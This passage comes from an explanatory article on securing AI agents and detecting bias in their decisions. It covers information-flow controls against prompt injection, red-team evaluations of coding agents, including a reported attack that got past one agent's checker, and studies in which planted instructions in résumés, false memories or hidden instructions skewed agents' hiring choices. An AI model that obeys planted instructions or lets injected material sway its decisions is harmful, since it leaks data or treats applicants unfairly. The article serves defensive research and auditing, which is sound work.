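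The team counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without checks and none against either agent with them. But FIDES completed 16 to 46 percentage points fewer tasks than the unprotected agent, depending on the type of work. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss for systems of this kind, including CaMeL, at up to 30% on AgentDojo as a whole. FIDES does better with a better model, and completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1.

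Some of the loss is unavoidable under these policies because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Prompt injection attacks rely on the same behavior.

The perfect security result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted whenever at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A real operator has no list of the fields attackers will use, and if they label a source as trusted when an attacker can write to it, the checks will let the attack through. FIDES also doesn't prevent an attacker from making a summary misleading, or an observer from inferring private information from the order of the agent's actions.

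### Asking a person only when the labels conflict

Kolluri and colleagues argue that figures like these overstate the drawbacks of information-flow control. In practice, an agent without it asks for approval before each consequential action, but evaluations count its tasks without counting the approvals. The evaluations then compare this agent with a protected one that gets no approvals.

PRUDENTIA builds on FIDES. It tells the main model about the labels and policies so that the model can plan around them. It also lets the user endorse a source, such as by vouching once for an email that contains ten tasks instead of approving ten actions. Using o3-mini with no approvals allowed, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that may not take consequential actions without approval. Endorsement also makes a mistaken approval more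 dangerous, because a user who vouches for a malicious email has cleared everything that follows from it.

Labels also have to persist between sessions. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that saves the details of a tampered invoice on Monday and receives a request to pay it on Tuesday. Their system, SPA, stores each result with its original label. On AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded with the flow checks on, but task completion fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because the checks rejected plans in which outside information led to an important action.

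When a tool supplies no labels, *APPA* (2026) records the source as unresolved and lets the data pass through intermediate steps rather than blocking it prematurely.

The newest of these systems, *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), extends labels to the command line, where nobody can reliably predict what a command will do. It runs each command in a sandbox and records which files the command opens and which sites it contacts. FLOWSH stages file changes until the command finishes, then checks them against the policy. It checks network requests before they leave, because they can't be undone once sent.

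Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks and on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, running each task three times. They compared it with a permissive sandbox that requested approval for any action it could not guarantee was safe.

| System | Office tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
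|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive sandbox, with approvals | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| FLOWSH, with approvals | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |
| FLOWSH, no approvals | 58.8% | 0 | 61.8% | 0 |

Without approvals, FLOWSH blocked the attack in all 40 runs, even though the test assumed that the attacker fully controlled the model once it had read the planted text. On office tasks, FLOWSH completed 6 of the 27 runs that mixed untrusted and confidential data, and all 24 of the others. It therefore interferes mainly with the combination that Willison warns about, which is where a control should interfere.

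The results with approvals assume an approver who refuses every action that an attack has influenced and allows everything else. Kim and colleagues have not tested whether real people decide better when they see the labels. Completed tasks also took 17% to 34% longer with FLOWSH.

The tested policy lets an agent send confidential data to any destination as long as the agent has read nothing untrusted, on the assumption that it is then doing what the user wants. The policy would therefore not stop such an agent from uploading the price list to a public site by mistake. An operator can remove this exception, but Kim and colleagues expect that to mean more approvals and fewer completed tasks.

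### Simpler checks on destinations and content

An operator can start by listing allowed destinations, which gives some of the same protection without tracking labels. According to Anthropic's documentation, the checker in auto mode treats only the project folder and its configured remote repositories as trusted by default. Operators have to add other company services to the list. Public snippet-sharing sites count as outside unless someone adds them.

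A list of sites is a coarse control because one site can host both private and public projects. An upload that is routine in a team's private repository would be a leak in a public one. The auto mode checker therefore also takes into account whether a repository is public, though often with little evidence. It treats a repository as private unless the host and name suggest otherwise or the conversation contains evidence it can read. It doesn't read the output of commands, so it would miss a lookup showing that the repository is public. A user who knows that the repository is public should say so.

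Secrets and confidential material need different rules. A secret, such as a password or access key, gives access to whoever holds it, whereas confidential material, such as unreleased source code, is something that some people are allowed to see. Auto mode's rules allow confidential material in a private repository, but never secrets or personal data from elsewhere.

Redaction removes sensitive details from a text before the agent or the recipient sees it. For example, a harness could replace customer names and account numbers in an error log with placeholders. Redaction works well for details with a recognizable format, but a filter for access keys will miss a paragraph about planned layoffs. Redaction also fails when the task needs the missing detail. FIDES's placeholders avoid that problem because the tool still receives the real value.

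Some actions should stay blocked even if the user appears to ask for them, since a checker can mistake a vague request for consent. Auto mode blocks sending code or secrets to an outside destination in this way, so a user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

These refusals can fail because the rules are written in ordinary language and the checker is a model that has to recognize when an action falls under one. Operators can also remove the built-in rule by accident if they write their own list and leave out the entry that keeps the defaults. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends fixed rules that the harness applies before the call reaches the checker. Those rules match the wording of a command, so they can miss a command that is worded differently. Blocking the destination at the network level doesn't depend on the checker's judgment or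 the command's wording.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested how well coding agents resist planted instructions. Anthropic commissioned the work and published the results. Each agent faced 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and repeated each one 10 times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data, financial fraud or stolen login details.

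| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a checker | With a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude results are little evidence of whether auto mode's checker helps, because the models resisted nearly every attempt without it. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, 0.09% is about 2 successes in 2,160. The Codex results are better evidence that a checker can help, since the success rate fell by more than two thirds.

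A system that scored zero may still be vulnerable. The 10 attempts at each scenario are close repeats, so the useful sample is closer to 72 than 720. Zero successes in 72 independent trials are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Trajectory Labs had also optimized the attacks against an older Claude model, whereas a determined attacker would tune them to the current one. The test used Trajectory Labs' own browser connection, without the safeguards in each company's browser tools. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of its checker.

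Willison called for more independent confirmation when the results came out. Later that month, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) relayed security researcher Johann Rehberger's report of an attack that got past auto mode about 80% of the time. The evaluation is good evidence of resistance to the attacks it included, but an operator with valuable data should still restrict what the agent can access and where it can send data.

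### Scoring the risk of a sequence

Labels would catch the public link to the price list, but someone has to supply them. DreamGuard instead tries to recognize dangerous sequences from examples. It uses a small neural network that keeps a fixed-size running summary of the session.

Before each action, the network predicts the resulting state and produces two scores. One estimates whether the action is harmful in itself. The other estimates whether the session is heading towards harm, and is averaged over recent steps so that weak signs can add up. DreamGuard then allows, holds or blocks the action. In the price-list example, it might hold the action that copies the list into the shared folder, before any link existed.

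Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, a collection of sessions in which risk builds up gradually, and tested it on separate sessions from that collection and on three other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Unsafe sessions in which it intervened | Safe sessions it interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
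| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

The first row shows the strongest results, but they are the least reliable because DreamGuard had trained on similar sessions. The test set was also probably very small, since both rates are multiples of 1/27 for every guard that Lin and colleagues compared on SafetyDrift. The other rows better indicate how DreamGuard would perform on unfamiliar work. On AgentDojo, a competing guard, AgentDoG-1.5, caught almost as many unsafe sessions (76.6%) and interrupted fewer safe ones (19.6%).

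DreamGuard's clearest advantage is speed. It averaged 25 milliseconds per check, while GuardAgent, which relies on a language model's reasoning, took 5 to 7 seconds. An operator could therefore run DreamGuard on every action. In a live test with an agent using GPT-5.1, it achieved a safety rate of 72.9% and preserved 90.4% of task utility, the best balance of the guards tested.

DreamGuard gave early warnings much less often outside SafetyDrift. On ASSE-Security, which covers data leaks and credential misuse, it intervened before the first harmful step in only 34.8% of unsafe sessions. Lin and colleagues used the SafetyDrift thresholds throughout and suggest that recalibrating them on an operator's own data could improve the results.

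## How bias enters an agent's decisions

An agent authorized to shortlist job applicants is allowed to reject them, so a permission checker or sandbox would not normally block a rejection. But the rejection may be biased, meaning it depends on something irrelevant to merit, such as the applicant's surname or place in the list.

Some biased decisions are unlawful discrimination. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other biases are usually lawful but still lead to worse choices, as when an agent prefers a famous brand or the first item on a page. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that shopping agents respond strongly to ratings, prices, product order and nudges (small cues that steer a choice). Ratings and prices are often relevant, so responding to them is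 a bias only if the agent gives them more weight than the user would.

The two kinds can overlap. A preference for applicants from famous universities may look neutral but exclude one ethnic group more than another.

### A hiring agent, step by step

Suppose an employer asks an agent to go through 500 applications for an IT support job and invite the best ten applicants to an interview.

1. The agent searches for résumés that resemble the job description. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an audit in which Wilson and Caliskan found that one such search method favoured White-associated names in 85% of comparisons. An applicant whom the search misses is out of the running at this point.
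2. It reads the résumés it has found. Removing names first does not make them anonymous. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on résumés without names and found that the languages an applicant spoke were enough to infer ethnicity, while hobbies and activities gave clues to gender.
3. It summarizes each résumé in a few lines. If the summary keeps one applicant's award and drops another's, the agent compares the two on unequal information from then on.
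4. It gives each applicant a score. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports tests of two recruitment platforms in which the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts. Generic AI-written CVs also scored higher than human-written ones, even though they lacked obvious information. Random variation favours no group, but it makes a real bias harder to detect.
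5. It ranks the applicants against each other. Their order in the prompt can now matter, and so can whatever they have written about themselves.
6. It sends the invitations or recommends applicants to a recruiter, who may not correct the bias. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants showed little bias on their own but followed severely biased AI recommendations about 90% of the time.

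Bias can come from the model itself, from material in the case, from the agent's memory or background information, and from other agents.

### Learned associations and the agent's own feedback

A model absorbs associations between groups and roles from its training text, and asking it about stereotypes is a poor way to find these associations. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) had models make decisions as simulated agents and found disparities by gender, ethnicity or political ideology in nearly all the simulations. More advanced models showed less bias when questioned directly but more in their decisions.

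The direction of the bias is also hard to predict. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a widespread tendency for models to score women higher, but also a study in which ChatGPT's evaluations reproduced the gendered wording of job advertisements in male-dominated fields.

An agent can also form a preference that was not in its training data. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models to act as a hiring consultant in an invented city whose residents came from four invented villages. The model filled 40 jobs, one at a time. For each job, it chose among four applicants, one from each village, and then learned whether the hire had worked out. A good hire earned one point. In the main version, every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job.

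Suppose the first janitor a model hires comes from the village of Tufa and does well. The model may then hire someone from Tufa for the next cleaning job, even though one success doesn't show that people from Tufa make better janitors. That hire will probably succeed too, and the model never learns that the other applicants would have done equally well.

Wu, Liu and colleagues measured how concentrated each village became in its own set of jobs. On their index, random hiring scores 0.25. Human participants scored 0.84, the leading models averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. Newer and larger models were generally worse, perhaps because they are better at finding patterns in past results, including meaningless ones.

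The scoring did not discourage this. Since all applicants were equally likely to succeed, a model that always hired from the same village for a given job would earn, on average, as many points as one that hired at random. When Wu, Liu and colleagues added a bonus for variety, which shrank each time the model hired from the same village for the same type of job, nearly all models scored lower on bias than both the random baseline and people given the same incentive, though Gemini remained biased. Asking models to be fair helped much less.

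The experiment exaggerates the risk for an agent that reads full résumés, because the applicants differed only in their village. In a similar task about placing refugees in cities, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. To develop the bias, an agent would also have to learn how its past choices turned out and remember the results, which a simple screening agent does not do.

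### Material in the case itself

Agents often judge applicants, sellers and authors by material those people wrote themselves. Bias injection means adding material, deliberately or accidentally, that sways a decision for reasons unrelated to merit. A planted instruction can do this, and so can ordinary praise or a false endorsement.

*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BiasRecBench, a benchmark with 200 cases each for hiring, online shopping and academic paper review. In the hiring cases, the best applicant met three criteria (education, experience and skills) and each rival met exactly two. The researchers recorded how often a model picked the best applicant, then added misleading material to one of the rivals and repeated the test.

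| Change to a weaker applicant | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement from an authority | 64.5% → 44.0% | 83.5% → 41.5% | 82.0% → 73.5% | 80.0% → 74.5% |
| Prestigious background | 64.5% → 54.0% | 87.0% → 87.5% | 82.0% → 72.0% | 80.0% → 86.5% |
| Irrelevant remark | 64.5% → 45.0% | 56.5% → 47.5% | 82.0% → 71.5% | 80.0% → 51.0% |
| Planted instruction | 64.5% → 25.5% | 67.5% → 94.5% | 82.0% → 61.5% | 80.0% → 55.0% |
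| First or last place in the list | 64.5% → 64.0% | 91.0% → 93.0% | 82.0% → 85.5% | 80.0% → 81.0% |

Endorsements hurt every model, while position hardly mattered. In the shopping cases, false claims of popularity lowered accuracy by 18.5 to 24.5 percentage points.

The individual figures are less certain than they look. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy before any change ranges from 56.5% to 91.0%, although it should not depend on what Tang and colleagues added later. The paper's text and tables also disagree in places. It is debatable whether a model that accepts a false claim of a senior job at Google is biased, since experience is one of the three criteria and the model's mistake is to rely on an unchecked claim.

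The effect depended heavily on the quality gap between candidates. In a separate test with GPT-4o, an endorsement lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 73.5% when rivals missed one criterion, but accuracy stayed at about 99% when they missed two. An employer who tests an agent only on obvious cases could therefore conclude that it is robust and still get biased decisions among close candidates.

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank ten invented résumés for an IT support job, then added a sentence to one résumé. The sentence either praised the applicant or told the model how to rank them, but added no qualifications. In one pool, all ten applicants had five years of experience. In the other, half had ten years and half had five.

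| Average places gained by the altered résumé | DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | DeepSeek-V3.2, instruction | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants equal | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Mixed pool, more experienced applicant | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Mixed pool, less experienced applicant | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

Baxi and colleagues understate the result for DeepSeek-V3.2 when they conclude that weaker applicants can occasionally outrank stronger ones. An applicant who gains 6.5 places in a pool of ten must finish, on average, in the top four, ahead of at least two of the five more experienced applicants.

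The advantage shrank as more applicants used the same trick, because they were competing for the same top places. In the equal pool with DeepSeek-V3.2, it almost disappeared once about 80% of the résumés contained the added text. The trick therefore helps an applicant most when few others use it, which is also when an employer has the least reason to look for it.

Both models are dated, and GPT-4o-mini was small even when it was new. The experiment covered one job and measured quality only by years of experience. Its figures are better evidence of how the manipulation works than of how much it would change a current hiring system's rankings.

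### Altered memory and background beliefs

Material in one résumé affects one decision, or one ranking. A false statement in the agent's memory can affect every decision that follows.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, adapted a classic psychology experiment to show this. The researchers told 64 agents they were students and placed them in meaningless groups. Each agent then divided points between two other students by choosing one of 13 options. When only one of those students was in the agent's group, low-numbered options favoured that group and option 7 was neutral.

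The agents favoured their own group when the other group also consisted of agents, but the preference vanished when Wang and colleagues told them that the other group was human. The researchers restored the preference by planting the false belief that the others were not human. They either wrote it into the agent's profile, a standing description that the agent consults for every decision, or added it to the notes that the agent saved after each round.

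| Situation | Average option when the other student lost double what the agent's group gained | Lost the same amount | Lost half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other group described as agents | 4.7 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Other group described as human | 6.7 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Human, false belief in profile | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Human, false belief in memory | 6.3 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Human, false belief in both | 6.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
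| Human, false belief in both, with a gate | 6.9 | 7.0 | 6.7 |

The altered profile had a small effect that faded over the session, while the altered notes had a large, lasting effect in two of the three versions. The gate in the last row checked information before the agent stored it and blocked unverified claims about who the others were. With the gate on, no significant bias remained.

This was a small laboratory game with no human participants, so it is weak evidence about whether deployed agents mistreat people. It is more useful as evidence about memory. For example, a hiring agent that saves the note "applicants from this agency leave early" after two bad hires could keep marking down that agency's applicants, even without an attacker.

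Background documents can mislead an agent in a similar way. In the workshop paper *The Illusion of Choice*, Choi, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared people with agents that made decisions on their behalf. Both relied on a system that looks up documents before it answers. In the manipulated version, some of the system's sources were corrupted, and it had hidden instructions to present the evidence misleadingly.

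Manipulation lowered the accuracy of decisions by up to 50 percentage points for people and up to 28 for agents. After new evidence, agents corrected their initial decisions 93% of the time and people 40%. But agents were worse at recognizing an honest system, and wrongly reported manipulation in 48% of cases, compared with 30% for people. An operator who relied on an agent's warnings would therefore get many false alarms.

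*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* found that models respond far more than people to defaults, suggestions and highlighted information, so the results above do not mean that agents are generally harder to mislead. The two studies used different kinds of manipulation, and an agent may be better than a person at revising a decision when the facts change but worse at ignoring how someone presents the options.

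### Exchange between agents

An employer may have one agent summarize applications, another score them and a third settle disputes. The later agents might correct an earlier agent's bias or add to it.

*Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with school records instead of job applications. The agents predicted which of 395 students would pass mathematics. Some received a hidden instruction to favour female or male students in borderline cases.

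Wu, Jiang and colleagues measured the effect by adding the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's. If the instruction lowers the predicted failure rate for women from 40% to 30% and raises it for men from 40% to 45%, the bias is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. Zero means the instruction had no net effect.

The largest system had three agents and a conventional statistical model. The first agent described patterns in the data, and the second predicted each result. If the statistical model agreed with the prediction, the system used the statistical model's answer; otherwise, the third agent acted as judge. The table shows the bias when the instruction favoured female students.

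| Model | Only the explaining agent instructed | Only the predicting agent | Only the judge | Sum of the three | All three instructed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.103 | 0.077 | 0.008 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 0.087 | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.055 | 0.053 | 0.076 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.040 | 0.065 | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.083 |

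Wu, Jiang and colleagues conclude that biased agents amplify each other, so that their combined bias exceeds the sum of the separate effects. Only the results for Gemini 3 clearly support this. GPT-5.4's combined bias is also above the sum, but the difference is within the margin of error, and for the other three models the combined bias is below the sum. In a simpler system with two agents and no statistical model, even Gemini 3's combined bias (0.497) was well below the sum of the separate effects (0.704).

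There is stronger evidence that a system can suppress one agent's bias. When only the predicting agent had the instruction, the system with the statistical model and judge showed 74% less bias on average than the two-agent system. The statistical model had not received the instruction, so it could outvote the agent or send the case to an unbiased judge. This protection weakened when the judge was biased too. Adding agents is therefore unlikely to help much if they share a source of bias, such as the same standing instructions.

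### Why bias is harder to block than deletion

Bias is harder to detect than the deletion of a live database because a single decision doesn't reveal it. Suppose an agent turns down an applicant and cites too little experience. The reason may be true, but the decision may still be biased if the agent would have accepted the same résumé under another name. Detecting the bias requires a comparison, such as a paired test with two résumés that differ only in the name.

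An agent's explanation of its decision does not reliably reveal bias. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found factors that changed a model's decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions but seldom appeared in its stated reasoning. Tan and colleagues also found signs that asking for reasons can increase bias.

Bias can also show up in totals, but only when there are enough decisions. US authorities see adverse impact when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, according to eWeek's *Stanford Study*. An agent that shortlists 30% of one group and 24% of another is exactly at that limit. To have an 80% chance of telling this difference from luck at the usual 5% significance level, an employer would need roughly 850 applicants from each group, which many employers will never have for one job.

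Combining different jobs to get a larger sample can hide adverse impact. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White applicants apply for each of two jobs at different employers. The first employer's system selects 30 Black and 50 White applicants, and the second employer's system selects 50 Black and 30 White applicants. Both jobs show adverse impact, but the combined selection rate is 40% for each group.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found this kind of masking in 4 million real applications to 156 employers, all screened by one vendor's algorithms. Earlier research had pooled the vendor's data and found little adverse impact. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found that 25.9% of applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants had gone to positions with adverse impact against their group. These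 figures are not the share of applicants whom the algorithms wrongly rejected. The data predate ChatGPT, so while they provide evidence about how bias stays hidden, they don't measure how biased today's agents are.

The same applicants were also rejected by several employers more often than would be expected if each employer had decided independently. If many employers use agents built on the same model, one bias could keep a person from getting several jobs, and each employer would see only its own rejection. By the time anyone compares the results, the jobs may already be filled.

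## Checking decisions for bias and correcting them

Employers can look for bias by running paired tests and by comparing how often the agent selects people from each group. They need both methods because each can find biases that the other misses.

### Running a paired test

Economists first used paired tests to study human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés, and those with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Gao, Jiang and Yan adapted the method to language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). They showed each model profiles that were identical except for the name and asked whether to call the applicant.

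A hiring agent also searches, summarizes and ranks, and bias can enter at any of these stages. An employer could test the whole agent like this:

1. Take a realistic application and make a copy that differs only in the name. Use many names from each group, because a single name may also suggest an age or a social class.
2. Put each version into its own copy of the same applicant pool, at the same place in the list. If both versions were in one pool, they would compete with each other and the agent might notice the duplicate.
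3. Run the complete agent on each pool with the employer's real instructions. Clear the agent's memory first, and replace the email tool with an imitation so that no invitations go out.
4. Record what happens at every stage. If one version never gets past the search, changing the scoring instructions will not help.
5. Repeat this with many applications. Also run some pairs with no difference at all, to see how often the agent's decision changes by chance.

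Only pairs with different outcomes carry information about bias. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the first group's version succeeds, and *c* the number in which only the second group's version does. Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which combines the two:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

Suppose an employer runs 500 matched pairs and 40 have different outcomes, of which 28 favour the White name and 12 the Black name. Then χ² = (28 − 12 − 1)² ÷ 40 = 5.6, which is above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap in success rates is 16 ÷ 500, or 3.2 percentage points. If the employer had instead compared 500 unrelated applicants from each group, with success rates of 30% and 26.8%, the same gap could easily have arisen by chance.

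An employer should also test signals other than names. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes an internal Amazon recruiting tool that learned to penalize résumés containing the word "women's". An employer can remove the name from a résumé and vary a club, college or language. The results are harder to interpret than those from name tests, since a second language may be a real qualification.

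Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, compared how models treated applicants linked to colleges of similar standing in the same cities. Some résumés mentioned an alumni group from Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others mentioned one from Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured applicants linked to the historically Black colleges.

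### Selection rates and the four-fifths guideline

The US four-fifths guideline uses the selection-rate ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If an agent selects 30 of 100 applicants from one group and 20 of 100 from another, the ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.30 = 0.67, below the threshold of 0.8.

The ratio does not take account of sample size, so an employer should also check whether the gap could be luck. The usual test divides the gap by its standard error:

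*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the overall rate. A *z* above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

| Applicants in each group | Selected | Ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 and 20 | 0.67 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 300 and 200 | 0.67 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 and 4,500 | 0.90 | 7.1 |

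An employer who looks only at the ratio would worry about the first row, where the ratio is below 0.8 but the gap could easily be due to chance. They would overlook the last row, where the ratio meets the guideline but the gap is almost certainly not due to chance.

Even a large *z* does not show that the agent treated similar people differently, because the two groups may have had different qualifications. A paired test rules out that explanation, but it can miss a rule that applies equally to everyone and still harms one group. Suppose an agent marks down anyone with a gap in their employment history. Both versions of a résumé contain the same gap, so changing the name makes no difference, yet the rule may exclude many people who took time off for illness. A plaintiff suing the software company Workday similarly alleges that hiring tools can infer health problems from signs such as medical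 leave (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*).

### Why fairness measures conflict

An employer might want to invite the same share of applicants from each group, give qualified applicants the same chance of an invitation whatever their group, and have invited applicants be equally likely to be qualified in every group. These aims conflict when the groups contain different shares of qualified applicants.

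Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply. The agent invites 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 25 |
| Qualified applicants invited | 40 (80%) | 20 (80%) |
| Unqualified applicants invited | 10 (20%) | 15 (20%) |
| Selection rate | 50% | 35% |
| Share of invited applicants who are qualified | 80% | 57% |

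The agent makes errors at the same rate in both groups, but the selection-rate ratio is 0.70, and an invited applicant from group B is less likely to be qualified than one from group A. If the employer invited more people from group B until the selection rates matched, unqualified applicants in group B would be more likely to be invited than those in group A.

Even an agent that invited every qualified applicant and nobody else would not fully resolve the conflict, because it would select 50% of group A and 25% of group B, a ratio of only 0.5. Employers therefore need to choose their measures before they see the results, or they will be tempted to report whichever looks best.

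They should also check where the label "qualified" comes from. If it comes from past managers' ratings and those managers were biased, an agent can match the ratings equally well for both groups and still reproduce the bias.

### Realistic prompts and anti-bias instructions

A paired test can also miss bias if its prompt is simpler than the employer's. Karvonen and Marks took real résumés from the IT sector, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

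With simple prompts, the anti-bias instructions seemed to work, and the gaps between groups were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include: the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points despite the same anti-bias instructions. For one open model, Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. With text from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

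Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks removed Meta's statements about diversity, which they had suspected were the cause.

The effects were hard to predict. When the models had to reason before answering, the gap caused by Meta's text disappeared, but it returned when they were told to accept only the top 10%. In a separate check, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's race or gender changed. It never mentioned race or gender in its written reasoning, so a recruiter reading that reasoning would not have been warned of the bias.

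### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop the model from using race and gender at all. Their method works on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

1. Run the model on texts that signal different groups, and average the activations for each group.
2. Use the difference between the averages to find a direction associated with race or gender.
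3. While the model reads a real résumé, move its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups.

For an activation *v*, a direction *u* of length 1 and a midpoint *m*, the edited activation is

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *m*)*u*

If White-associated texts average 6 along the race direction and Black-associated texts average 2, the edit sets every résumé's value along that direction to 4 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

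This reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 in all of them. It also reduced the gap caused by college affiliation, even though Karvonen and Marks had found the direction using different texts that signaled race explicitly. This is good evidence that the models were responding to race and not just to the colleges' reputations.

The edit reduced general ability only slightly for most models. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points across the four models edited. The bigger limitation is that an employer who uses a closed model through another company's service cannot edit its activations. The edit also affects only the chosen attributes, and Karvonen and Marks did not test it on age or disability.

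### Results on newer models

Karvonen and Marks tested models from 2025 and earlier, while Gao and colleagues included models released up to April 2026. Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 racial pairs on each of 14 models, using real entry-level job advertisements. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

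The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while 10 of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap on race or gender.

These results match Karvonen and Marks's on the direction of recent bias, but the study was not a replication. Gao and colleagues' prompts named the employer but did not describe its culture, demand high selectivity or include anti-bias instructions. They also required a one-word answer, and many of the models were small. The smaller gaps therefore don't show that current models would be fair with an employer's real prompt.

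In under three years, OpenAI's models went from favouring White names to favouring Black names to showing no significant gap. An employer should therefore repeat a paired test whenever the model changes. The selection-rate ratio is a poor substitute. If the favoured group's rate is 50%, a 2-percentage-point gap gives a ratio of 0.96, which easily passes the four-fifths guideline.

### Preventing bias before a decision

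Some controls aim to stop irrelevant information from affecting the decision. An employer can hide names, photographs and dates of birth from the agent, although models can still infer ethnicity and gender from the rest of a résumé. The employer still needs a record of attributes such as ethnicity, gender and age to check selection rates, so it should keep them in a separate file that the agent cannot read. For example, Workday said in court filings that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

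Fixed scoring criteria leave the agent less room for vague preferences. For an IT support job, the employer might specify points for relevant experience, a certificate and examples of solving technical problems. The agent scores each criterion separately and quotes the evidence, and an ordinary program adds up the points and selects the top ten. The scoring prompt can then omit the company's culture statement and any instruction to be highly selective, both of which caused gaps in Karvonen and Marks's tests. But they did not test this design, and a criterion such as an unbroken work history can still disadvantage a group.

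The agent should also separate evidence from applicants' claims about themselves. An isolated model could extract jobs, dates and certificates into a form and leave out praise, endorsements and anything addressed to the agent. The scoring model would receive only the form, with each item marked as verified or claimed. This should remove most of the advantage an applicant gains from writing "this is the strongest candidate". The first model would still copy a false job title into the form, where it would go undetected unless someone checked it with the former employer.

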